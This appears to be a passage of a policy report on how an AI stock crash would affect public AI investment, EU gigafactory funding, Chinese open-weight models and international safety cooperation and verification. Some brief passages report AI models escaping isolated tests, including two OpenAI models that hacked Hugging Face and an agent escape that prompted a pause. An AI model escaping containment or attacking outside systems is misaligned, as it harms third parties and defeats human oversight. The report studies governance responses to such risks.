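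In Britain, most of the new computing will belong to American companies or their partners. Microsoft alone pledged 22 billion pounds in September 2025, some of it to be spent with Nscale, one of the cloud companies whose projects Microsoft now watches more closely. The Gulf programmes also depend on the United States. Abu Dhabi is building a campus where OpenAI would be a main customer, and in November 2025 the American government licensed the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips to each of two state-backed companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. Gulf governments have more cash than most, but it comes largely from oil, and a world recession would lower the oil price.

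### Europe's gigafactories before and after October

On 30 July 2026, the EU opened its tender for up to seven gigafactories, which are very large data centres for developing advanced AI. The Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) described the tender as an attempt to close the gap with the United States and China. The European Commission hopes that just over 10 billion euros of public money will attract another 20 billion from companies, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

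Much of the public money for the EU's AI gigafactories has not been committed yet. The EU has committed 1 billion euros from its current budget, which runs to 2027, and the participating states must at least match it. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that another 4 billion depends on the next EU budget, which governments have yet to agree on. With matching money from the states, about 2 billion euros is firm and 8 billion is not. A crash in 2027 would come while governments are bargaining over the next budget.

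The EU and its member states promise to buy computing time from an AI gigafactory once it is running, but they will not pay to build it. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. Private partners must therefore raise the full cost, at least 4 to 5 billion euros, before they receive any public money. The promise should help them borrow, because lenders know that part of the revenue is safe, but the partners still have to find customers for the rest of the capacity.

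Those customers may well be American. The tender allows hyperscalers to act as "anchor" customers, and Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for public control of digital infrastructure, objects that this could leave Europe dependent on the companies it wants to escape. If the hyperscalers cut back after a crash, the gigafactories could lose some of their largest prospective customers. The hyperscalers would also have spare capacity in Europe that they could rent out cheaply. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that most of the chips will be American in any case.

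On 22 October the European Commission extended the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December because nobody had bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It had received 76 proposals in mid-2025, when companies could express interest at no cost.

The evidence that the sell-off caused the extension is weak. The S&P 500 had reached its record only 16 days before the extension, and companies bidding for contracts of this size usually file close to the deadline. Investors also had concerns that predated the sell-off. In September the head of the Portuguese-German chamber of commerce said that German investors were interested in Portugal's bid but worried about bureaucracy, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Portugal is offering up to 200 million euros for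 computing time, which the EU would match. The combined 400 million euros would cover at most a tenth of the cost of a gigafactory.

South Korea had the same trouble during the boom. Its tender for a national AI computing centre attracted no bidders in May 2025 or again in June. The terms gave public bodies 51 percent of the company and let them later require the private partners to buy their stake. The government cut the public stake to less than 30 percent and dropped the buyout clause, and in October 2025 a group led by Samsung SDS, an information technology company, bid. The EU could probably also attract bids by improving its terms for investors, but the public would then bear more risk or have less control.

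### What happens if half the private money leaves

Suppose a public data centre is planned to cost 100 million euros, with 35 million from the state and 65 million from private investors, which is close to the split the EU hopes for. The investors then halve their contribution to 32.5 million.

1. **The centre keeps its planned size.** The state must pay 100 − 32.5 = 67.5 million, so the public share rises from 35 to 67.5 percent. The state pays almost twice what it had planned.
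2. **The state keeps to its planned sum.** The budget is 35 + 32.5 = 67.5 million, so the centre is about two-thirds of its planned size. The public share rises to 35 / 67.5, or 52 percent, although the state has not spent a cent more.

Both figures are 67.5 percent only because exactly half the private money left. If a quarter had left, the state would have to pay 51.25 percent of the cost to keep the centre the same size, or accept one 83.75 percent as large.

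Cheaper chips would offset some of the loss. If servers and networking equipment accounted for 65 percent of the cost, as they do at Alphabet, their price would have to halve before 67.5 million euros could pay for the original 100-million-euro centre. Nvidia could absorb such a cut, because its chips cost less than a third of their price to produce, but it would be very unlikely to offer one unless orders had collapsed.

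If the EU lost half of the 20 billion euros it hopes to raise privately, 20 billion would be left in all, enough for between four and five of the seven centres. Keeping all seven would take 20 billion of public money. The EU's 17 percent limit means it could not fill much of the gap, so member states would have to, and the likelier result is fewer or smaller centres. Public spending on AI could still rise relative to private spending, so claims that a crash had "strengthened" sovereign AI should be treated with caution.

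### How much room governments have

The sums are small next to government budgets. The EU's 10 billion euros, spread over several years, is about 0.05 percent of the EU's annual output. South Korea's 10 trillion won is about 1.4 percent of its 2026 government spending. Most governments could therefore afford their AI programmes even in a recession, if ministers thought them important enough.

But small programmes with few beneficiaries are also easy to cut. In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had never set the money aside. Ten months later it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in the same city. AI shares were rising at the time of both decisions, so neither was a response to a crash.

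Borrowing has become more expensive. On 18 November 2026, according to Xinhua, the ECB said that long-term government bond yields were at their highest in two decades and would probably rise further. If European governments borrowed another 10 billion euros for the gigafactories at 4 percent, the interest would cost 400 million a year. Germany could pay that without much trouble, since it changed its constitution in 2025 to allow a 500-billion-euro infrastructure fund outside its normal debt limits. France, whose 2025 deficit was about 5 percent of output, well above the EU's 3 percent limit, would have to find savings elsewhere. In a downturn, the gigafactories might therefore go to the countries that could still pay, even if other countries had better sites.

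Rescuing companies could cost far more than any of these programmes. Akhil Bhardwaj, who teaches strategy at the University of Bath, argues in *If the AI bubble does burst* that governments are making AI companies too important to fail by building their products into schools, hospitals and courts. Bhardwaj notes that Britain's bank rescues after 2008 ended up costing 23 billion pounds, about 700 pounds per taxpayer. The total is more than ten times what the British government has promised for its AI plan.

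The comparison with banks goes too far. When a bank fails, its customers can lose access to their wages and savings. An AI company's data centres and models could keep running under new owners after an ordinary bankruptcy, and a hospital might be able to switch to another company's model within months. A British government would have a strong reason to guarantee that services continued, but a much weaker one to protect shareholders. Most of the companies are also American, so they would ask Washington for money first.

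### Public research after 2008

The best evidence on how governments treat technology budgets in a slump comes from research spending. *Public R&D investment in economic crises* (Pellens, Peters and colleagues, 2024) covers 29 mostly rich countries between 1995 and 2019. It estimates how government research budgets, and the state funding that laboratories and companies reported receiving, moved with economic growth, controlling for each country's debt, deficit, interest rates and size.

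Over the whole period, an extra percentage point of economic growth was associated with about 0.45 percent more public research money received and 0.34 percent more budgeted. But in years when the economy shrank, public research spending stayed roughly flat on average.

The response differed between countries, which Pellens and colleagues grouped by their position in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking that combines about 80 measures, from education to patents. In the top ten, public research spending grew faster during recessions. Each percentage point by which the economy shrank was associated with about half a point of extra growth in the money received, so a 4 percent contraction would have added about two points. Budgets followed the same pattern, but that result is statistically weaker. In lower-ranked countries, spending held steady. Britain, Germany and South Korea were in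 the top ten, while France and Japan were in the next group.

This is moderately good news for public AI research, but it is harder to apply to data centres. The ranking dates from the end of the period, so some countries may have been leaders partly because they had kept spending through earlier recessions. Part of the stability comes from salaries, since universities can't easily dismiss permanent researchers, whereas a government can postpone a data centre far more easily. The study also measures only the years of contraction, and some of the cuts came later. Other research that Pellens and colleagues cite found that most EU countries maintained or raised their research budgets between 2008 and 2010, but that some then struggled to sustain them. Spain and Greece made severe cuts, while Germany expanded its programmes.

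Private partners' spending held up less well after the 2008 financial crisis. *Innovation in Times of Crisis* (Filippetti and Archibugi, 2010) uses an April 2009 survey of 5,238 companies in the EU, Norway and Switzerland, which covered spending on all kinds of innovation. About 40 percent of the companies had raised their spending between 2006 and 2008, and 11 percent had cut it. Only 11 percent said they had raised it in the six months before the survey as a direct result of the downturn, while 27 percent said they had cut it. Companies that raised spending outnumbered those that cut it only in Switzerland, Sweden, Austria and Finland.

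The two questions covered different lengths of time and the later one mentioned the crisis, so the drop looks somewhat larger than it was. More than 60 percent of companies said they had kept their spending the same. Companies held up better in countries with well-trained workers, a large high-tech sector and deep financial markets. An AI crash would hit high-tech companies and their investors first, so those strengths might protect a country less than they did in 2009.

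### Quaero, Europe's answer to Google

In April 2005 the French president Jacques Chirac and the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder announced a joint project to build a European search engine, later called Quaero. They feared that American companies, Google above all, would control access to information. The arguments for sovereign AI now are much the same.

The partners disagreed about what to build. The French wanted to search images, sound and video, while the Germans cared more about text and making documents easier for computers to interpret. Germany left at the end of 2006 and set up its own programme, Theseus, with about 200 million euros, half of it public. In March 2008 the European Commission allowed France to give Quaero 99 million euros towards a total cost of 199 million. Work ran until the end of 2013.

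Public money paid for useful research. The French electronics company Thomson led a group of more than 20 companies and public institutes that developed speech recognition, translation and image search, and built datasets to test them. One partner, the search company Exalead, sold its technology to businesses, and the French software company Dassault Systèmes bought Exalead in 2010 for 135 million euros.

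Quaero never produced a search engine that the public used instead of Google. Its entire five-year budget was about what Google spent on research and development in five or six weeks of 2008. More money alone might not have helped, because Google improved its results by tracking what hundreds of millions of people searched for and clicked on, and subsidies could not buy those users.

The project survived the financial crisis. Thomson could not meet the terms of its debts in 2009 and had to restructure them under court protection, but the research continued for four more years. It probably helped that the money went to many partners and that France had approved its contribution in advance. A gigafactory would be more vulnerable to a crisis because it needs billions from a few investors before it can open. But buying computing power is much easier than building a product that people prefer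 to Google's. A government that wants to give its universities and companies enough chips can buy them directly with public money.

### Chinese open-weight models as a cheaper option

A government that wants a model under its own control can now adapt an open-weight model to local languages and laws instead of training one from scratch. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that the release of one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, contributed to a sharp fall in American and South Korean chip shares in July 2026. If cheap models caused a larger crash, governments would lose private partners and gain an alternative to American suppliers at about the same time.

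Singapore has gone furthest in public. In 2023 it set aside 70 million Singapore dollars (about 52 million US dollars) for models suited to Southeast Asia, about 1 percent of the cost of one European gigafactory. Its national programme had used Meta's Llama models, but in late 2025 it trained a version on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. *The Real Export in China's AI Boom Is the Foundation* (China Economic Net, 2026), an opinion column on a Chinese state website, presents this as a victory for Chinese technology and adds that the model runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. The trade press confirms the change (Ho, 2026, *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*). But Singapore had released a version built on Google's open-weight Gemma a few months earlier, so it still has a choice of suppliers.

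Others have done the same with less publicity. In 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and the Tokyo company ABEJA, which had received help from a government computing programme, used Qwen for its Japanese reasoning model. The lower prices of Chinese models attract businesses across Asia, according to CNA's *China's cheaper AI tokens a double-edged sword for Asian businesses* (2026), though experts warned them to consider more than price.

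South Korea, by contrast, is paying for a contest to build a national model and wants the winners to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped the team of Naver, the country's largest search company, partly because its model's image-processing component came from Qwen, a Chinese model. So Chinese models have so far been a reason for South Korea to spend public money. That may be easier for South Korea than for most countries, because it has its own chipmakers and several capable AI companies.

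American companies use these models too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China investigated three of them, and the committees' Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details:

- Airbnb uses customised Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
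- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own flagship model on one from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an outside developer worked it out.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use the models. For the same reason, it is hard to measure how much foreign governments use them.

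The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American telephone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later set aside 5 billion dollars to replace it. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open-weight models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Other governments might welcome American open-weight models, which could let them avoid depending on China without paying for a large training programme themselves.

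The comparison with Huawei is weak because AI models are usually easier to replace than thousands of radio masts. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The chairmen have a stronger case when they warn that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, and that its developer can change the terms. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

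A government that had downloaded a model could keep using it, but the model would soon fall behind the newest ones. Even cheap models need computing power. A small model may run on a laptop, but a national health service using a large one for millions of patients would need many chips, whoever trained it. Governments that choose Chinese models may therefore save money on training but still want the data centres, and the arguments over private partners and American chips would continue.

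## Would states cooperate more or less on AI safety?

A government that buys its own chips still cannot protect itself alone from a dangerous model built in another country. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test and hacked Hugging Face, which developers worldwide use. Incidents like this give states a reason to cooperate regardless of share prices. It is less clear whether a crash would make them more willing to cooperate, because the two worst financial crises of the past century had opposite effects.

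### Bank rules after 2008, tariffs after 1929

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, first met in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. In April 2009 they agreed to triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion and created the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators look for weaknesses in the financial system. By November 2010 they had endorsed new rules on bank capital, known as Basel III. For every $100 of loans, weighted by risk, the old rules required a bank to have $2 of shareholders' money. Basel III requires $4.50, or $7 if the bank wants to pay dividends freely.

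Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, argues in *The System Worked* (2014) that this cooperation helped prevent a second Great Depression. World trade was back at about its 2008 level by the end of 2010, and the World Trade Organization found that the import restrictions of the first year affected at most about 1 percent of world imports. In *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014), Eric Helleiner gives more credit to the dollars that the Federal Reserve lent to other central banks than to this cooperation, and notes that the Financial Stability Board has no power to compel compliance. By the World Bank's count, 17 G20 members raised trade barriers within months of pledging not to. Still, cooperation survived the crisis, and countries cooperated more on bank capital than they had before.

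Economic cooperation between states mostly collapsed in the 1930s. In June 1930 the United States raised its average tariff on taxed imports from about 40 to 47 percent, and other countries retaliated. The volume of world trade fell by about a quarter in three years. In the summer of 1933, 66 countries met in London to stabilise currencies and lower tariffs, but President Franklin Roosevelt rejected the currency plan and the conference broke up.

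In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed a lack of leadership. He argued that some country has to keep buying foreign goods and lending abroad in a slump, and rescue banks in a panic. Britain could no longer afford to do this, and the United States did not want to. Barry Eichengreen and Douglas Irwin later found another cause in the gold standard. Countries that stayed on it raised tariffs the most because they had given up the better tools of cutting interest rates and letting their currencies fall.

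The London Naval Treaty resembles a limit on AI more closely than anything the G20 did. In April 1930, six months after the Wall Street crash, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and with France and Italy they extended a halt on building new battleships to 1936. The governments were in an expensive naval race, and all of them wanted to save money. But American and British leaders had begun the talks before the crash, so the slump may only have helped to finish them. The treaty didn't last. A nationalist shot the Japanese prime minister who had accepted it, and Japan abandoned naval limits in 1936.

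### Which of these conditions hold for AI

| Condition | 1930–33 | 2008–10 | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading state that will pay or give ground | no | yes, the United States | no, the United States opposes new AI bodies |
| International bodies already in place | weak ones | the IMF, the Basel Committee on bank rules, G20 finance ministers | many, but they mostly advise |
| Agreement on what failed | none | banks with too little capital | partial |
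| Room to fight a slump by other means | little, for countries on the gold standard | a lot | not much, because of inflation |
| Existing ways to check compliance | tariff laws were public | national bank supervisors | hardly any |

The situation for AI is closer to 2008 in that international bodies already exist, but closer to 1933 in that the United States is reluctant to lead. The United States holds this year's G20 presidency, and the group's leaders are due to meet in Miami later this month. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, Stan (2026) reports that a White House official said in September that the United States would press the other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. American policy had hardened before the market peaked, so the sell-off cannot explain it.

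Many people think only a crisis will produce an agreement on AI. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, notes that the League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki (Chesterman (2026), *Architecture Without an Architect?*). He allows exceptions, such as the quick 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) also argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction have become too serious to ignore.

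The kind of crisis matters more than its size. In December 2009, with the recession barely over, governments were cooperating on new rules for the banks that had just failed, but the same governments met in Copenhagen and could not agree on binding cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. By the same logic, an AI crash that began with unpaid data-centre loans should lead the G20 to discuss those loans. It would help safety cooperation only if people connected it with dangerous models, as they would in the IMF's scenario, in which a loss of control frightens investors.

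### Do people worry less about distant dangers in a recession?

Cooperation on long-term risks also needs some public support. The recession after 2008 is a good test of whether a downturn weakens that support, because pollsters were already asking Americans about climate change. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen (2011) found that when a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment", and were less likely to tell pollsters that global warming was happening. In California, people in counties with rising unemployment were less likely to name the environment as the state's most important issue.

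Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal (2012) reached a similar conclusion from more than thirty years of polls, and found the same pattern in Europe. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who thought the effects of global warming had already begun fell from 61 percent in March 2008 to 50 percent two years later, while unemployment rose from 5.1 to 9.9 percent. If unemployment caused the whole drop, each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered belief by about 2.3 points. Scruggs and Benegal expected belief to recover along with jobs, and by 2017 it had reached 62 percent.

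Unemployment probably did not cause the whole drop. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz (2017) used interviews with the same people before and after the recession, and found that those in places with worse economies had not changed their minds any more than others. The two researchers attribute the change mainly to what politicians said. Interviewing the same people twice gives stronger evidence than comparing different people in different years, so 2.3 points is best read as an upper limit.

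In Gopinath's scenario, a dot-com-sized crash would cut American growth by 2.5 percentage points. By a common rule of thumb, that would raise unemployment by about 1.25 points, which at the highest estimate would lower public concern by about 3 points. A shift that small would seldom change a government's policy. Concern about AI also may not fall in a downturn the way concern about climate change does, since many people already blame AI for lost jobs. A recession could easily make them more worried about AI, but they would be worried about their wages rather than about losing control of a model.

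### Safety cooperation at the end of 2026

The international network of government AI safety institutes has dropped the word "safety" from its name, as have the British and American institutes. Chesterman adds that the 2025 summit in Paris replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action", and that many who attended thought it resembled a trade show. It was the third in a series that began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The fourth took place in New Delhi in February 2026. These changes in emphasis all happened while AI shares were rising.

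The United Nations decided in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue between governments on AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, proposes building the whole system of AI governance around the UN, which would be a large change from present practice. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states still make the decisions in multilateral AI forums, however many companies and campaigners attend, and that their agreements are mostly not legally binding.

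China also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai this year. A Brookings Institution briefing for a July meeting was titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They share some worries. Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers that researchers at Anthropic describe, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But in November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, the Financial Times reported (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, 2026).

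Britain is making the most ambitious attempt to bring the United States and China together. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). Under the proposed Manchester Compact, people would keep the power to intervene in AI systems, developers would report incidents, and independent experts would check safety (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027 G20 Presidency*, 2026). The government is putting the agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, despite pressure from Parliament (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the plan but warns that it needs both the United States and China.

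Burnham announced his plan eight days after AI shares fell on 14 September. It seems more likely that the company leaders' warnings alarmed both investors and politicians than that the fall in shares prompted the plan.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have also signed ten principles for responsible development, the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles III invited them to meet (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Negotiations began close to the market's peak, about two months before the announcement, so the sell-off at least did not stop the companies from signing.

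### Who pays for safety work

| Activity | Who pays | Exposure to a downturn |
|---|---|---|
| National AI institutes | governments, through yearly budgets | easy to cut, but small |
| Summits | the host government | low |
| UN panel and dialogue | the UN's existing budget and voluntary gifts | high, and already short of money |
| Safety research inside companies | the companies | high at companies that depend on investors |
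| Independent research groups | mainly a few wealthy donors | high if the donors hold AI shares |

Britain's AI safety institute has about 66 million pounds a year, roughly one pound per resident, and is probably the best funded in the world. Its American counterpart received about 10 million dollars in 2024. Governments could afford to keep such institutes in a recession, but the institutes have few defenders and could be cut when ministers look for savings.

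The UN was short of money long before October. Its members approved a regular budget of 3.45 billion dollars for 2026, about 7 percent less than for 2025, largely because some members, above all the United States, had not paid what they owed. When the UN discussed global AI institutions in 2024, Chesterman writes, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

There are few public figures for what companies spend on safety. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. This happened while AI investment was booming, so high share prices do not guarantee safety spending. A cash shortage would give managers another reason to cut it.

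Donors are the group whose money depends most directly on AI shares. The largest charitable funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), spent about $64 million on it in 2024, by one estimate more than half of the funding from outside the AI companies. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz and another big donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, both invested early in Anthropic.

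The AI safety field lost a large donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX's charitable fund had committed about 160 million dollars that year, much of it to reducing AI risk. The fund closed within days, and some recipients later had to pay grants back. FTX was a fraud, however, and ordinary foundations give much more steadily. American foundations lost about 17 percent of their assets in 2008 but gave only about 2 percent less the next year.

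Donations could even rise during a correction, because the donors' shares have gained so much. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the closing price of 20 November, 1 percent of the company was worth about 15 billion dollars, so a founder who owned that much would have pledged 12 billion. If the shares then lost 80 percent, the pledge would be worth 2.4 billion. Spread over 20 years, that would be 120 million a year, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2024. Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. Founders also usually cannot sell shares for about six months after a company goes public.

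### How a crash would change the incentives

States that are racing have two reasons to refuse limits. They fear the other side will cheat, and they hope to win. A crash would affect both motives, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state that races alone gains 60 and its rival loses 60, nobody gains if both race or neither does, and racing costs 40.

1. Whatever the rival does, racing improves a state's position by 60 for a cost of 40. Both race, and both end up at −40. An agreement not to race would leave both at 0.
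2. A state that signs and then races in secret ends up at 60 − 40 = 20. If the rival catches it and starts racing too, it ends up at −40. With a probability p of being caught, cheating pays 20 − 60p on average, so it stops paying once p is above one-third.
3. If a crash raises the cost of racing to 55 for both states, cheating pays only 5 − 60p. A chance of about 8 percent of being caught is then enough to deter it.
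4. If the crash raises the cost to 70 for one state only, that state stops racing. Its rival can now have 20 by racing alone or 0 by signing an agreement, so it has no reason to sign.

An AI safety agreement is easier to keep if the United States and China are equally short of money, and can become impossible if they are not. Chinese AI companies rely more on state money than American ones do, which suggests the shortage would be unequal, but the 40 percent fall in Chinese AI shares is evidence that it would be more equal. Both governments could also decide that AI is too important to limit spending on, and fund the race themselves.

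A crash could also make governments keener to protect markets for their own companies, as the United States did when its 2009 stimulus law required public projects to buy American steel. Governments might then see foreign safety tests as trade barriers. But companies would also have a commercial reason to support common standards, since a company short of cash would much rather pass one test that ten countries accept than ten different ones.

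**Chip export controls** could tighten or loosen. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia still earned about 17 billion dollars there in the financial year that ended in January 2025, 13 percent of its revenue. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of a fairly advanced chip, the H200, in return for 25 percent of the revenue, so the government was open to such deals even during a boom. If other customers cut their orders, Nvidia would lobby harder to sell to China. A 25 percent fall in its total sales would cost it about 29 billion dollars per quarter, and sales to China could replace only part of that.

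The pressure for tighter controls comes mainly from national security officials and from Congress, where senators recently questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips that reached China. The controls also get stricter in Chatham House's scenario for a burst bubble, in which the United States relies more on military customers.

Chinese writers say the controls make safety cooperation harder. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, says that repeated rounds of controls have eroded trust between the great powers and stalled work on military AI and joint risk assessment. The World Internet Conference also says the controls leave less room for cooperation. China has an interest in making this argument, but looser controls would remove one of its main stated objections. They would also put more chips in China, where foreign inspectors would have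 to keep track of them.

### Three statements on the pace of AI

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

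Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure about what comes next as if it had to choose between 8 equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before, although he knew they would show competitors where it stood, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A company that was behind its rivals and needed new investors would find it much harder to publish its scores.

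Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). But he sees three problems with the measure. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Companies could easily game it. It would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

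In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's combined index rose about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading American models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Two years at half speed would put AI one year behind, which is still a longer delay than a moderate crash would cause.

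青原's essay in *Qiushi*, published on 16 November, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals humans did not intend and even threaten human survival. A shorter version on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), kept the warning. The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. 青原 suggests that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and build trust from there.

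None of the three presents limits as a response to falling share prices. Altman and Brockman discuss markets as competition, which they credit with driving progress. They also say that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost". That is an argument for shared rules whatever the state of the market, though a company that is short of money would feel the cost of a pause more. Kaplan's stated worry is that AI systems might improve themselves without human oversight. The Qiushi essay mentions finance only to say that a few rich countries receive 91 percent of the industry's venture capital, though an earlier commentary in the journal, 钟言's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), presented the July hack as proof that the United States leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety.

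### Checking that others keep an agreement

Nobody outside a data centre can see what its chips are computing, so without a way to check, each state has to trust its rival not to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes what checking large training runs would involve. Inspectors would first have to find the chips, which they could do now by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Later, chips that nobody could tamper with might prove their location by exchanging signals with servers in known places.

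Inspectors would then have to account for what the chips had been doing. Suppose an agreement bans any training run that uses more than 50 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. To rule out a violation there, inspectors would have to account for at least 166 million of them, or 77 percent. They could not safely ignore smaller sites either. A data centre with 5,000 chips has only 10.8 million chip-hours in 90 days, but five working together would have 54 million.

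Inspectors could check a data centre's declarations by rerunning a sample of its work on computers that both sides trust. They could also restrict the connections between small groups of chips, so that each group could answer users' questions but the groups could not train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think most such methods need years of research. One kind of secure add-on processor might be ready in under two years and could be fitted to existing chips. Until then, states would have to make up for weak technology by letting inspectors in, which takes much political will.

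Less construction would give researchers more time and inspectors fewer new sites to visit, but a crash would also have two drawbacks. First, bankrupt cloud companies would sell their chips to whoever wanted them, possibly in countries outside the agreement, and Scher and Thiergart think checks are easier when few governments hold the chips. Second, old chips would stay in use longer. If every AI chip sold from 2029 had a tamper-proof location device, chips with the device would provide about 66 percent of computing power at the end of 2030 without a crash, 56 percent if spending stopped growing, and 50 percent if it halved. These figures use the earlier estimates of how much computing the hyperscalers would buy and count everything bought since the start of 2026. After a crash, inspectors would have less computing to watch, but they would have to watch a larger share of it in person.
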